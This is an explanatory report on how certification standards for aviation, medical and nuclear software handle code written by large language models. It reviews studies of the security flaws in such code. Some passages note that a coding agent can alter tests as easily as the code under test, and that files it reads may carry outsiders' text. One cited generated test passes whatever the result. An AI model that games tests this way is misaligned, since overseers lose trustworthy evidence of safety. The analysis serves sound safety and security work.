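# Security Risks of LLM-Generated Code in Aviation, Medical and Nuclear Software

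## How software for aircraft, medical devices and reactors is built and approved

Mission-critical software is software whose failure can kill people, release radiation or destroy a vehicle or plant. Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power stations depend on it, and regulators in each industry judge whether it is fit for use. Engineers in these industries have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and check code. A model can write a page of plausible code in seconds, but that code may contain an ordinary mistake or a weakness that an attacker could use. Development and approval rules that predate the models largely determine whether such faults reach working aircraft, medical devices and reactors.

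In a fly-by-wire airliner, the flight control computer reads the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors many times a second and calculates where each moving surface on the wings and tail should go. An error can cause the loss of the aircraft. An infusion pump delivers fluids into a patient at a set rate. Its software typically stores a library of drugs with dose limits, keeps time, logs deliveries and raises alarms. A fault can give the patient too much of a drug, too little, or the right amount too late. A reactor protection system monitors the reactor and rarely has to intervene. It compares measurements such as neutron flux and coolant pressure with fixed limits, usually in several redundant channels. When enough channels detect a breach, it shuts the reactor down, typically by inserting the control rods.

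Testing alone cannot show that software for aircraft, medical devices or reactors is fit for use, because no team can try every input. The maker of a pump motor can estimate how often it will wear out from the records of similar motors, but software does not wear out. It fails when particular inputs trigger a fault that has been there since the code was written. Regulators therefore ask for assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the software does what it must and nothing harmful. Much of that evidence concerns how people built and checked the software.

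### How the standards grade rigour

Because evidence is expensive to produce, the standards assign software an assurance level and require more evidence where a failure would do more damage. The governing standard in civil aviation is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. It has five levels, from A, the most demanding, to E. Each level except E has a list of objectives, which are statements the developer must show to be true, for instance that the source code is traceable to the low-level requirements. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives 71 objectives for Level A and 69, 62 and 26 for Levels B, C and D. Level E has no objectives, but the developer must still justify assigning software to it.

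| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some of those aboard, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much higher crew workload, discomfort, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
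| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but Level A requires a second person to do the checking for 30 objectives, compared with 18 for Level B. Level A also sets a stricter test criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition independently affects its decision. Flight control computers are normally Level A.

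The level depends on what a failure would do, which is determined by a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, not by the programmers. EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance in its guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), but DO-178C is not itself a law. Applicants may propose another way if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. Those who use DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

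Medical software follows IEC 62304, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which letters its classes in the opposite order, with A as the least severe. The current definitions come from an amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). Software belongs to class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the remaining risk is acceptable after accounting for protections outside the software. If the risk is still unacceptable, the class depends on the worst possible harm. Software that could cause a non-serious injury is class B, and software that could cause death or serious injury is class C. A pump maker that added a mechanical limiter to cap the flow regardless of the software's commands could argue for a lower class.

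The class determines how much work the manufacturer must do. For all three classes, the manufacturer must test the finished software system against its requirements and record which test covers which requirement. For classes B and C, it must also check each software unit and have a procedure for identifying the kinds of defect that the chosen programming technology tends to introduce. Only class C requires a design for each unit that is detailed enough to implement correctly.

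A second edition has been in preparation for years. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft would replace class A with level I and classes B and C with level II. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, reported in July 2026 that the working group had just worked through nearly 1,500 comments and was about to issue another draft. It thought publication might slip to 2029. Classes A to C remain in force until the new edition is published.

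Nuclear standards set software requirements according to how important the software's function is to safety. IEC 61226 sorts a plant's control functions into three categories. Category A functions play the principal role in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences, category B functions support them, and category C functions have an indirect role. IEC 60880 sets the rules for software that performs category A functions, such as reactor protection, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C.

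The United States uses a simpler division, in which equipment is either safety-related or not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written IEEE 603, an engineering standard for safety systems, into its regulations. In its regulatory guides, it also endorses other standards, including IEEE 7-4.3.2 for computers in safety systems and IEEE 1012 for verification. IEEE 1012 has four integrity levels, and the NRC expects safety system software to meet the highest, level 4. The same protection system design can therefore be classified as "category A" in another country and "safety-related, integrity level 4" in the United States, although the work required is broadly similar.

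### One requirement, from statement to evidence

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a drone detect and avoid other aircraft, developed to the Level B objectives. The project was a university case study, not a product in service, but it shows the usual chain of steps.

The chain starts with a requirement that the system detect traffic within its surveillance volume, the region of sky around the drone that its sensors cover. From this the team wrote a high-level requirement, which defines what the software must do but not how, and then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. One of these specifies that when the sensor status is active, the traffic detection function retrieves the sensor inputs. Another sets rules for rejecting inputs whose range or angles fall outside safe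 limits. The team then modelled the behaviour in Simulink, an engineering design program, used a conventional code generator to turn the model into C, and wrote the code that joins the parts by hand. It ran 44 test cases drawn from the requirements, and all passed.

At every step, the team recorded which item came from which. This record, called traceability, links each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. Engineers can follow the links to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested. They can also trace code back to its requirements to find code that has none, such as a leftover debugging command, which may be harmless in normal operation but very useful to an intruder.

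The drone team also found gaps in its requirements. When it checked a draft with a tool that searches a logical model for counterexamples, the tool found a case in which the software identified a collision threat but made no avoiding manoeuvre. One requirement had not specified when a manoeuvre should begin, and another had not specified how to rank several threats at once. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements, which are behaviours that appear during design or coding and do not come directly from a higher-level requirement. DO-178C expects developers to write down and justify derived requirements. A programmer or language model that fills such a gap in the code without recording it has made a safety decision that nobody else has reviewed.

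Verification is independent when the person who checks an item is not the person who wrote it. Authors tend to reread their own misunderstandings as correct, and a second reader may not share them. DO-178C does not require the checker to come from an outside firm. In the drone project, the reviewer named on the checklists was one of the report's two lead authors, who according to the report had not helped draft the requirements under review. IEEE 1012 goes further in its strictest form, which requires the checkers to have their own technical staff, management and budget.

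Umer describes a company that develops Level A flight control software with five to ten developers. Another 22 to 40 people work alongside them, not counting project managers: systems engineers, builders of test environments, testers, and specialists in configuration management, quality assurance and certification. The company had traditionally released about one new version a year. Typing the code is a modest part of the work in such an organisation, so a tool that speeds up only the typing leaves most of the work unchanged.

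The regulator sees the resulting records but relatively little of the code. An aviation applicant submits a plan for certification at the start, undergoes audits at set stages, and finishes with a summary that shows how the work met the plan. Two gaps remained at that point in the drone project. An early test run had exercised only 62% of the statements and 39% of the decision outcomes in the file that chooses a manoeuvre, partly because the code generator had added support functions that the tests never reached. The team had also not fully carried out the integration phase, but an auditor who read only the summary table would have missed this because the tracking tool showed the objective for a complete and correct integration output as 100% fulfilled.

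The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a safety assurance case for infusion pumps in its 2014 guidance. The manufacturer makes a claim, for example that the pump will not over-deliver because of a software error, then supplies evidence such as test data and analyses, and argues why that evidence is sufficient. The FDA also suggests a traceability analysis that links every hazardous situation to at least one control and shows that each control works in the final design. For nuclear plants, the NRC examines the design and the development process when a plant applies for a licence or for permission to change its protection system.

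### Safety and security

Safety engineering developed to handle faults that arise without an adversary, such as a broken sensor, a tired nurse's mistake or a programming error, while security deals with faults that an adversary can exploit. For medical software, IEC defines security as protecting information and data so that unauthorised people or systems cannot read or modify them and authorised ones can still access them. The definition does not mention patients, but an infusion pump's data include the dose, so an unauthorised change could harm a patient.

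A buffer overflow is an old and common programming error in which code copies a message into a buffer, a stretch of memory reserved for incoming data, without checking the message's length. A long message runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever lies next to it. The FDA lists buffer overflow among the causes of software errors in pumps, alongside uninitialised variables and memory leaks. On a pump with no network connection, the error may surface once in years, perhaps as a frozen screen and an alarm. If the same pump is connected to a hospital network, anyone who can reach it can choose the message's length, contents and timing. The pump might stop, or it might carry on at a rate that no clinician set. An error that was a minor reliability problem can then be used to injure a patient, even though the code is the same. The FDA's guidance reflects this by counting every device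 connected to the pump as part of the pump system and naming intentional and unintentional security breaches among the sources of hazards.

In 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using the Hospira Symbiq, a networked infusion pump, because an unauthorised user could have taken control of it and changed the dose. Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any case in which this had happened to a patient.

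An adversary also undermines some of the arguments that safety engineers rely on. Redundancy works because random failures rarely affect several channels at once, but channels that run the same code share the same weaknesses, so one attack may disable them all. Medical software classification has a similar weakness. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, but they may lower its class if something outside the software protects against the failure. If that protection is a second program on the same network, an attacker may be able to reach both. Reactor protection systems are harder to reach because plants generally keep them separate from office networks and the internet. However, they still occasionally receive new software, and isolation does not protect them from weaknesses already in that code.

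### Where the language model comes in

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, including source code. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol). A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this thousands of times for a long file. According to Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the networks learn patterns of context and meaning from existing code, so an engineer can describe a function in plain language and get back C++ or Python. Later stages of training, in which developers reward code that passes tests, have greatly improved the results. However, the generating procedure does not prove that the code meets the requirement. The model processes the requirement as part of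 the text it continues, and the same request can produce different code at another time.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The program around the model carries out each command and adds the result, such as a compiler error or a failed test, to the model's input. An agent can therefore find and fix many of its own mistakes, which a model that answers only once cannot do. It also has more ways to do damage. If it has permission to edit the whole project, it can alter a test as easily as the code under test, and the files it reads may contain text from outsiders. Agents can also make verification less independent, because if one agent writes a function, its tests and the trace links between them, all three can rest on the same misreading of the requirement.

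Automatic code generation is not new in these industries, as the drone project shows. A conventional generator translates a design by fixed rules that its maker can examine. This makes it feasible to show that the tool can be trusted enough to skip checks on its output, a process called tool qualification. A language model has no such rules to examine, so for now assurance depends mainly on checking the code it produces.

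Once engineers have accepted a piece of generated code, it is ordinary source code that they can read, trace to a requirement, test and compile. The model that wrote it stays on the developer's computers. A model that runs inside the aircraft or device is harder to check. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which can be traced to a particular requirement, and running every line of the program in a test reveals little about how it will respond to an unfamiliar input. Some medical imaging products already contain machine-learning models, and regulators are developing separate rules for them. When a model is used only to generate code, the product contains only conventional software, and the risks depend on whether the checks on that software catch the model's mistakes.

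## Why engineers in these industries use language models to write code

Programmers make up perhaps a fifth of the staff at the flight control company that Umer describes, so a tool that halved their time would save only about a tenth of the total labour. Engineers have therefore tried language models on requirements, tests and documents as well as code.

### Cost, staff and old code

New aircraft and devices tend to contain more software than the ones they replace, and more code generally means more requirements, tests and trace links. *Mind the Economic Safety Gap*, by Kreutz, Drabek and Beck, warns that safety engineering is becoming a substantial cost in many development projects. Much of the work also needs specialists who are hard to find. For example, a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, typically takes expert workshops and several rounds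 of review. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* calls hazard analysis a bottleneck as systems grow more complex.

Teams doing safety-critical work often reconstruct the reasons for a design when certification approaches, instead of recording them when they make the decision. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a proposal for using models in systems engineering, identifies this as a persistent weakness. A model could help engineers record their reasons as they go. It could also produce a convincing reason that nobody had at the time, so the engineer who made the decision still has to confirm the record.

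Maintaining old code adds to engineers' workload. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are the industrial computers that run plant control logic. According to Schneider Electric, which sells industrial control equipment, the veteran engineers who program them are retiring, and their successors must work out years of old logic before making even a minor change. The company says that up to 80% of a machine's program can stay the same from one project to the next, yet engineers spend most of their time deciphering existing code. It uses these figures to promote its own coding assistant and does not explain how it obtained them, but the difficulty is common where equipment stays in use after the people who programmed it have left.

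Competition is the least documented of the pressures. A contributor to an online discussion, *AI-Generated Code Now Runs in Medical Devices, Power Grids, and Vehicles*, argues that firms in lightly regulated markets can release generated device code sooner and with less checking, which pushes regulated rivals to lobby for weaker rules, but names no firm that has done this. Pressure from customers is easier to document. The US Department of War has issued a call for AI coding tools, which Tapley (2026), in *When AI Writes Code, Who Governs the Dependencies?*, welcomed as a way to close the gap with the commercial sector. Tapley was writing for Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components.

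### What engineers use the models for

The evidence on requirements comes mainly from trials. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) had models produce hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements from descriptions of real systems, and compared the results with experienced engineers' work. According to Fraunhofer IKS, simply asking a model to list hazards works poorly because the answers often lack a consistent structure. In a survey of embedded software (the software built into devices and machines), Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that product teams already use AI less formally to explore requirements.

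The most detailed account of using language models to write code on live projects comes from the car industry. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which nine volunteers at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier, used a coding assistant on their own production tasks in C and C++. They could ask it to generate or edit a function, or to verify one against a set of coding rules. Afterwards they rated the improvement in their productivity at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, a little above the midpoint. Four of them used the assistant daily and four rarely.

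Verification received four of the ten votes for most-used tool, and generation and editing received three each, a difference too small to establish a preference. A more informative result is that developers also ran the verification tool on code that people had written. The researchers, most of whom worked for Amazon Web Services, relied entirely on the developers' own answers. They kept no record of whether anyone committed the generated code to the project, so the pilot shows that engineers used a model during production work but not that its code reached a car.

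Testing is the most common use in the survey that Help Net Security describes, with 28% of respondents citing testing and validation, 19% code generation and 10% security scanning. Tests are an attractive use because a project needs many of them and they do not normally ship in the product, but a bad test can still let a fault through. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test calls the function twice and treats the second result as the "expected" answer, so it passes even when the temperature is wrong.

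The use of models for trace links is at an earlier stage. Seres, whose company Astra Labs sells software for this kind of work, lists traceability analysis among the tasks in aviation and space projects that a model might at least partly automate. The AUMOVIO assistant relied on requirement numbers that engineers had already put in the comments above each function. A conventional program looked up the full text of those requirements and gave it to the model, so the model did not have to decide which requirement a function met, which is the judgement a reviewer most needs to check.

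The use of language models to write code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) has moved from trials to commercial products. Schneider Electric offers an assistant that generates, explains and tests PLC programs using its own libraries, and claims that it cuts development time by up to 30–50%. According to Zinovyeva and colleagues, a research system called LLM4PLC raised the rate of successful code generation from 47% to 72% by training a model further and having it repair its code after checks. Schneider describes PLCs as the basis of assembly lines, chemical plants and energy systems, so a product for that broad market is not evidence that engineers use language models for reactor protection.

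Explaining an old program is a much smaller step than translating it into a newer language. Schneider's assistant maps an existing program so that an engineer can find the part that needs changing, and the original code keeps running. A translation replaces that code, so the team must show that the new version behaves like the old one, including its timing and any quirks that other equipment depends on. Help Net Security does not include translation in its list of uses, and Schneider does not claim to offer it.

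### Sorting the uses by risk

A model that tidies a paragraph and an agent that rewrites a control loop need very different precautions. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE International, classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by their impact, the model's autonomy, and the observability of its output. Thomas and Wagner call this the IAO taxonomy in a German summary.

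A separate scheme in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) defines levels for two of these properties, autonomy and impact. Autonomy runs from 0 to 3. At level 0 the model improves what a person has written, and at level 1 it makes suggestions that an engineer must approve one by one. At level 2 it carries out whole tasks while people monitor it and step in when necessary. At level 3 its output goes straight into use. Impact is low when a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse, medium when it can spread into later work, and high when the model directly influences the system's design or behaviour. The scheme combines the two scales into four grades of risk.

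| Risk | Autonomy and impact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Both low | Help with documentation, looking up information |
| Low | Moderate autonomy or limited impact | Summaries, checking requirements for consistency |
| Medium | Medium to high autonomy, moderate to high impact | Generating requirements, proposing designs, deriving test cases |
| High | High autonomy, influence on critical or safety-relevant parts | Output that directly affects control logic or verification results |

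By these definitions, an engineer who asks for one function and reads it before accepting it is working at level 1. A coding agent that edits a dozen files while the engineer watches is working at level 2, even if the resulting code is the same.

Observability matters because people can only correct mistakes they notice. A reviewer can read a generated function, compile it and run it. A generated list of hazards is just as easy to read, but the dangerous mistake may be a missing hazard. The problem with Seres's temperature test is even harder to notice, because the test looks like evidence and passes every time. Two uses with the same autonomy and impact can therefore need quite different checks.

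### Who uses the tools, and how the figures arose

Articles and forum posts often repeat that about 80% of embedded software teams use AI. The forum discussion that raised the competition argument cites only "a recent industry survey" for this figure, probably RunSafe Security's *AI in Embedded Systems* (2025). That survey found that 80.5% of respondents used AI tools in embedded development, and Help Net Security's account of it describes the uses in the same words as the forum discussion, "code generation, testing, or documentation".

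RunSafe sells protection for embedded software and stresses the need for it in its report. It surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. The 80.5% is therefore a share of individual respondents, though the forum post presented it as a share of teams. In its announcement, RunSafe does not explain how it recruited respondents or how many of them worked on software at the highest assurance levels.

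A larger share, 83.5%, said they had deployed AI-generated code to production systems. This is odd, since it exceeds the share who said they currently use the tools, but some may have stopped using them or answered for their whole organisation. According to RunSafe, the systems include medical devices, industrial controls, vehicles and energy infrastructure. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how critical the code is. In a pump, for example, the code could control dosing or display the battery level.

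Black Duck, which sells software security testing, also surveyed more than 750 people in the field in 2025 and reported that 89% of development teams use AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organisations prohibited the assistants, but 75% of those, or about 19% of all organisations surveyed, admitted that developers used them anyway. Both surveys found widespread use, but they come from companies that gain when customers worry about insecure code. Neither figure measures how much generated code ends up in a certified product.

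*Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer et al., 2026) draws on more than 30 interviews with large and small manufacturers, AI developers and makers of engineering software. It reports that near-term gains are concentrated in structured, repetitive work and in pulling together large amounts of data. This fits the task figures, where testing ranks above code generation. But early adopters ran into numerous obstacles, according to *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes* (O'Neil, Lock et al., 2025), a study of the views of engineers in Britain and the United States.

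### The dispute over bans

Some safety engineers reject the premise that adoption is inevitable. In July 2025 a member of a mailing list on system safety described the replacement of conventional code by language models as "inexorable". In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) replied that this did not match the industry he knew. Standards have governed safety-critical code for decades, and as far as he knew none of them provided for code generated by a language model. His quick answer to whether such code could satisfy them was "no". IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. A model might output a claim that they had all been met, but Ladkin thought no person would take it seriously.

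This is a strong argument against letting a model replace the development process. It is weaker against an engineer who traces, reviews and tests a generated function as if a colleague had written it, because people then supply the evidence that Ladkin says is missing. *AI as Consumer and Participant* similarly argues that safety-critical industries already let engineers use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the output. However, its proposal covers engineering knowledge and explicitly excludes the certified products, so it supports using models for work around the code better than it supports generated flight software.

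Human checking also takes effort. Researchers at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York (CfAA) argue that an organisation must work out how a generative tool can fail, take steps to prevent or catch those failures, and monitor whether the steps work. They compare this effort to building a custom software system rather than using a purchased one. A use that looked good in a prototype may turn out not to be viable.

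The main reply to calls for a ban is that nobody could enforce one. The best-known version is *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026), an opinion essay published on the defence website War on the Rocks on 25 March 2026. People have since cited it as a finding that untraceable AI-generated code runs throughout defence supply chains. Sandelin works on AI at NATO's communications agency and states that the views are his own. He argues from general software figures, such as a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI generates 20 to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories, and reasons that defence systems built on commercial and open-source software must contain some AI-generated code. The command-and-control system he describes is a "plausible scenario", and he identifies no real defence system that contains AI-generated code.

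The reasoning about enforcement is stronger than the claim about prevalence. A function looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so a buyer cannot tell which did by inspecting it. Only a record made when the code was generated could show its origin, and Sandelin says no one in the supply chain keeps one. Employers also tend to reward fast work, which favours developers who ignore a ban. Black Duck's figures suggest that many do, and their employers then cannot give the generated code extra scrutiny.

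Still, a defence ministry that buys a system built on Linux is in a weaker position than a company that writes its own flight control software. The company can restrict which tools run on its development computers. It must also produce requirements, reviews and tests for its code, and an auditor can enforce that without knowing who wrote it. Some record of authorship is still useful because independent verification depends on it. Sandelin wants buyers to demand records from suppliers even if those records are imperfect, and Seres wants aviation projects to track every generated item and whether someone has reviewed it. Thomas and Wagner treat both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection as risks, so a ban would not resolve their concerns either.

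### What is publicly known to be in service

Limited searches of public sources found no approved avionics product or FDA-cleared medical device whose maker or regulator says it contains model-written code. The searches did not cover reactor safety systems. Manufacturers rarely publish their source code or describe how they wrote it, so such code could be in service without the public knowing. If RunSafe's respondents are right, some medical devices in service already contain it, although the company names no product.

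Many announcements about AI in these industries concern a model that runs inside the product, not one used to write its code, so they are easy to misread. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the European regulator's first approvals of AI systems may go to ones that warn of runway overruns and detect traffic. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its software, which the company describes as the first medical device software to use language models that deal directly with patients. Neither report establishes who or what wrote the surrounding code.

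Other firms are preparing for generated code. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) refers to more than a dozen companies working on cockpit products that will either use code written by AI or collect information for AI to process, but gives no separate count for each. The consultancy Innolitics has published a guide, *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), and AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a tool that pairs generated code with formal proof. These examples show that suppliers expect a market, which is weaker evidence than an approved product would be.

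None of these sources documents an accident caused by model-written code, though none was intended to find one. A third of the organisations in RunSafe's survey had experienced a cyber incident involving embedded software in the previous year, but Help Net Security notes that the respondents did not attribute these directly to AI. The most specific account comes from a contributor to the anonymous forum discussion, who describes a drug pump controller written with GitHub Copilot. The controller reportedly passed its tests but could miss a dose when two interrupts (signals that make the processor break off its current task) arrived within microseconds of each other. The contributor says formal verification exposed the fault, but does not name the company or device, or report any harm to patients.

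## Security weaknesses in generated code and in the tools that produce it

Ordinary testing did not reveal the mistake that caused the pump controller to miss doses. Security flaws are often even harder to find by testing, because many appear only when someone sends the program an input that no honest user would send. Language models introduce many of these flaws by accident when they leave out a check. An attacker can also cause them by tampering with the model or with the material it reads.

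### Why models leave out protections nobody asked for

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies, traces insecure code to the way models are trained and prompted. Training rewards code that runs and satisfies the literal request, but people usually leave the security requirements unstated. For example, an engineer who asks for a function that stores a sensor reading at a given position in a table may not mention positions beyond the end of the table. Code that doesn't check for such positions still does everything the engineer asked for and passes any test that uses valid positions.

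Training examples add to the problem because a model tends to write code like the code it was trained on. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) studied GitHub Copilot, then a new coding assistant. In tasks about checking input, its C code often used outside values without checking them, while its Python code for websites mostly checked them. They suggested that published C code checks input less often. The surrounding code also affected Copilot's output. When they asked it to check whether a website user was a moderator, 11 of its 22 programs had a password or similar secret written into the code. That fell to 1 of 22 when the file already loaded its database password from outside the program.

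A model that omits a protection may still be able to write it. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 142 tasks in each of C++, Java and Python. When the prompt did not mention security, an average of 21.8% of the programs were safe, and only 8.2% of those in C++. Adding a request for secure code raised the average to 84.3%. The average reached 95.4% when the prompt named the weaknesses that another language model had predicted were likely in each task.

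The researchers also checked that the models were not just responding to security vocabulary. On four smaller models, naming relevant weaknesses made 91.2% of programs safe, compared with 44.2% for weaknesses picked at random.

The 21.8% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary code, because some of the tasks explicitly ask for the flaw. One tells the model to copy a long string into a ten-character array using a function that never checks the length, so a model that follows the instruction is scored as unsafe. The scores also come from a small language model trained to recognise unsafe code, which agreed with human labels on about 84% of a sample. The increase to 84.3% is still good evidence that the models had knowledge of secure coding that they had not used, since the prompt did not explain how to write safer code. But part of the increase may be because the models took the request for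 security as permission to ignore unsafe instructions.

In mission-critical software, an omitted protection is often a gap in the requirements as well as in the code. DO-178C bases tests on the requirements, so if none of them covers a position beyond the end of a table, the team may never test one. If a model adds the check without being asked, the code must also handle a failed check, for example by discarding the reading or raising an alarm. That behavior is a derived requirement, which someone has to record.

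### The weaknesses that matter most in embedded code

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of security flaw. Researchers use it to design test tasks and classify the flaws they find. Many of its entries concern websites and databases, but several are especially dangerous in devices programmed in C.

Missing bounds checks cause buffer overflows and can also let a program read memory it should not. In one of Pearce and colleagues' tasks, Copilot had to turn three random numbers into text. Its top-ranked answer reserved 32 characters for each number, although a number of that type can need 48. The random numbers in this program never get large enough to overflow that space, so the program would run correctly. The flaw would become dangerous if an engineer reused the code for a value received over a network.

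Integer overflow occurs when a calculation gives a number too large for the variable that stores it. The stored value may wrap round to a small or negative number. When Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to add up a quarter's sales from monthly figures, 17 of its 20 programs had this weakness. In an infusion pump, the same mistake in the running total of fluid delivered could make the total appear to fall, so a limit on it would stop working. A wrapped number can also pass a bounds check that the true value would fail.

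In 58 of the 66 programs Copilot wrote for tasks that involve requesting memory, it also used the memory without checking that the request had succeeded. Many rules for embedded C forbid requesting memory while the device is running, so a model that follows them would avoid this flaw.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found 82 hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written into the program itself, in 567 Python programs generated by seven tools. Many were keys that a website uses to sign its users' login sessions. The owner of a website can usually replace a hard-coded credential quickly, but a device maker may install the same program on thousands of pumps. Anyone who extracts the key from one pump could then gain access to the rest, and the maker would have to update them all.

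The same programs often handled passwords badly. Many stored or compared them as plain text. Others hashed them with SHA-256, a sound algorithm that is too fast for passwords because it lets an attacker test guesses quickly. In many devices, checking digital signatures matters more than password handling, since a signature check may be the only thing that stops a pump from installing unauthorized software.

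De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found that how securely model-written programs checked signatures on login tokens depended heavily on the programming language. The check was insecure in 71% of working C programs and 73% of working Go programs, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The insecure programs used the right key but did not restrict which of several related algorithms the signature could use. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it reads a token, so nearly every Python program named one. A device maker could apply the same idea by giving the model an in-house C library whose functions have no insecure option.

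Broken access control lets people do things that their role should forbid. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built by describing them to an AI. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability, and broken access control was the largest category. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to embedded work, in which a model designed a register, a small store for settings inside a chip, that was supposed to lock once set. The lock blocked changes made by the normal route, but not those made by a second route that lets other hardware write to memory without involving the processor. The design passed its read and write tests. A pump would have the same flaw if its touchscreen required a code to change a dose limit but its network connection did not.

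Embedded software also has weaknesses that depend on timing. In a race condition, such as the one in the pump controller, the result depends on which of two tasks runs first. Abtahi (2025), in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, tested software that GPT-4 and similar models had written for FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices. The tests covered race conditions, buffer overflows and inputs that could make the device stop responding. Abtahi reports that models often introduce security flaws in such software and miss its real-time limits. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models did particularly badly on chip and firmware tasks involving power, clocks and resets, where many failures concerned the order and timing of events.

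### How often the flaws occur

The most familiar figure, that about 40% of AI-generated programs are vulnerable, comes from Pearce and colleagues' 2021 study of Copilot. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious way of completing the code could introduce a particular weakness, and they collected 1,689 completions. In the main experiment, which covered 18 weakness types, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs contained the weakness being tested. The researchers did not look for other weaknesses or check whether the code worked. They chose situations where mistakes were likely, so the 40% does not estimate how often ordinary generated code is vulnerable. The figure is also five years old and describes a tool that suggested code without running or correcting it.

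Morkonda and colleagues used plain-language versions of many of these situations to test seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini. They published the comparison in 2026, but the models date from about 2024. Given 81 requests for Python code, the tools produced 567 programs containing 995 vulnerabilities. The share of programs with at least one vulnerability ranged from 73% for Amazon CodeWhisperer to 90% for four of the other tools. These rates exceed Copilot's partly because the researchers checked every program for 12 types of weakness.

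The researchers rated 98% of the vulnerabilities high or critical, largely because they gave each weakness type a single severity rating, and 11 of the 12 types rated high or critical. The ratings did not account for what a flaw would do in a particular program. In about a quarter of all the vulnerabilities, the generated code had left a website debugging mode switched on. For six of the types, the researchers relied on GPT-4o to find the flaws, including those in its own code.

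#### What security prompts change

The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that engineers could avoid most flaws by asking for secure code. Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*. They gave 424 Python tasks to GPT-4o and to LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, under five sets of instructions. GPT-4o produced no code for 338 of the tasks when given a one-line instruction, so the researchers compared its results under the four more detailed sets. The plainest of these asked only for good-quality code, and the strictest warned that hostile users might attack it.

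Between these two versions, high-severity problems fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of all problems the analysis tools found in GPT-4o's code. The share of its programs with at least one problem fell only slightly, from 76.3% to 72.0%. For LLaMA, that share fell from 75% to 65%, but the severity of the problems did not improve.

The two teams drew their tasks from the same public collection, so the tasks alone probably don't explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues tested newer models, which may respond better to security instructions. The teams also measured safety differently. Urmi and colleagues used two static analysis tools, Bandit and CodeQL, which inspect code without running it. Bandit gives a low-severity warning whenever a program loads Python's standard module for running other programs, even though that module is often the safer choice. Some of the remaining problems may therefore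 be improved code that still triggers a warning. When Xu and colleagues tried CodeQL on labelled examples, it was right only about half the time. Their own judging model did far better, but they had trained it specifically for this kind of example.

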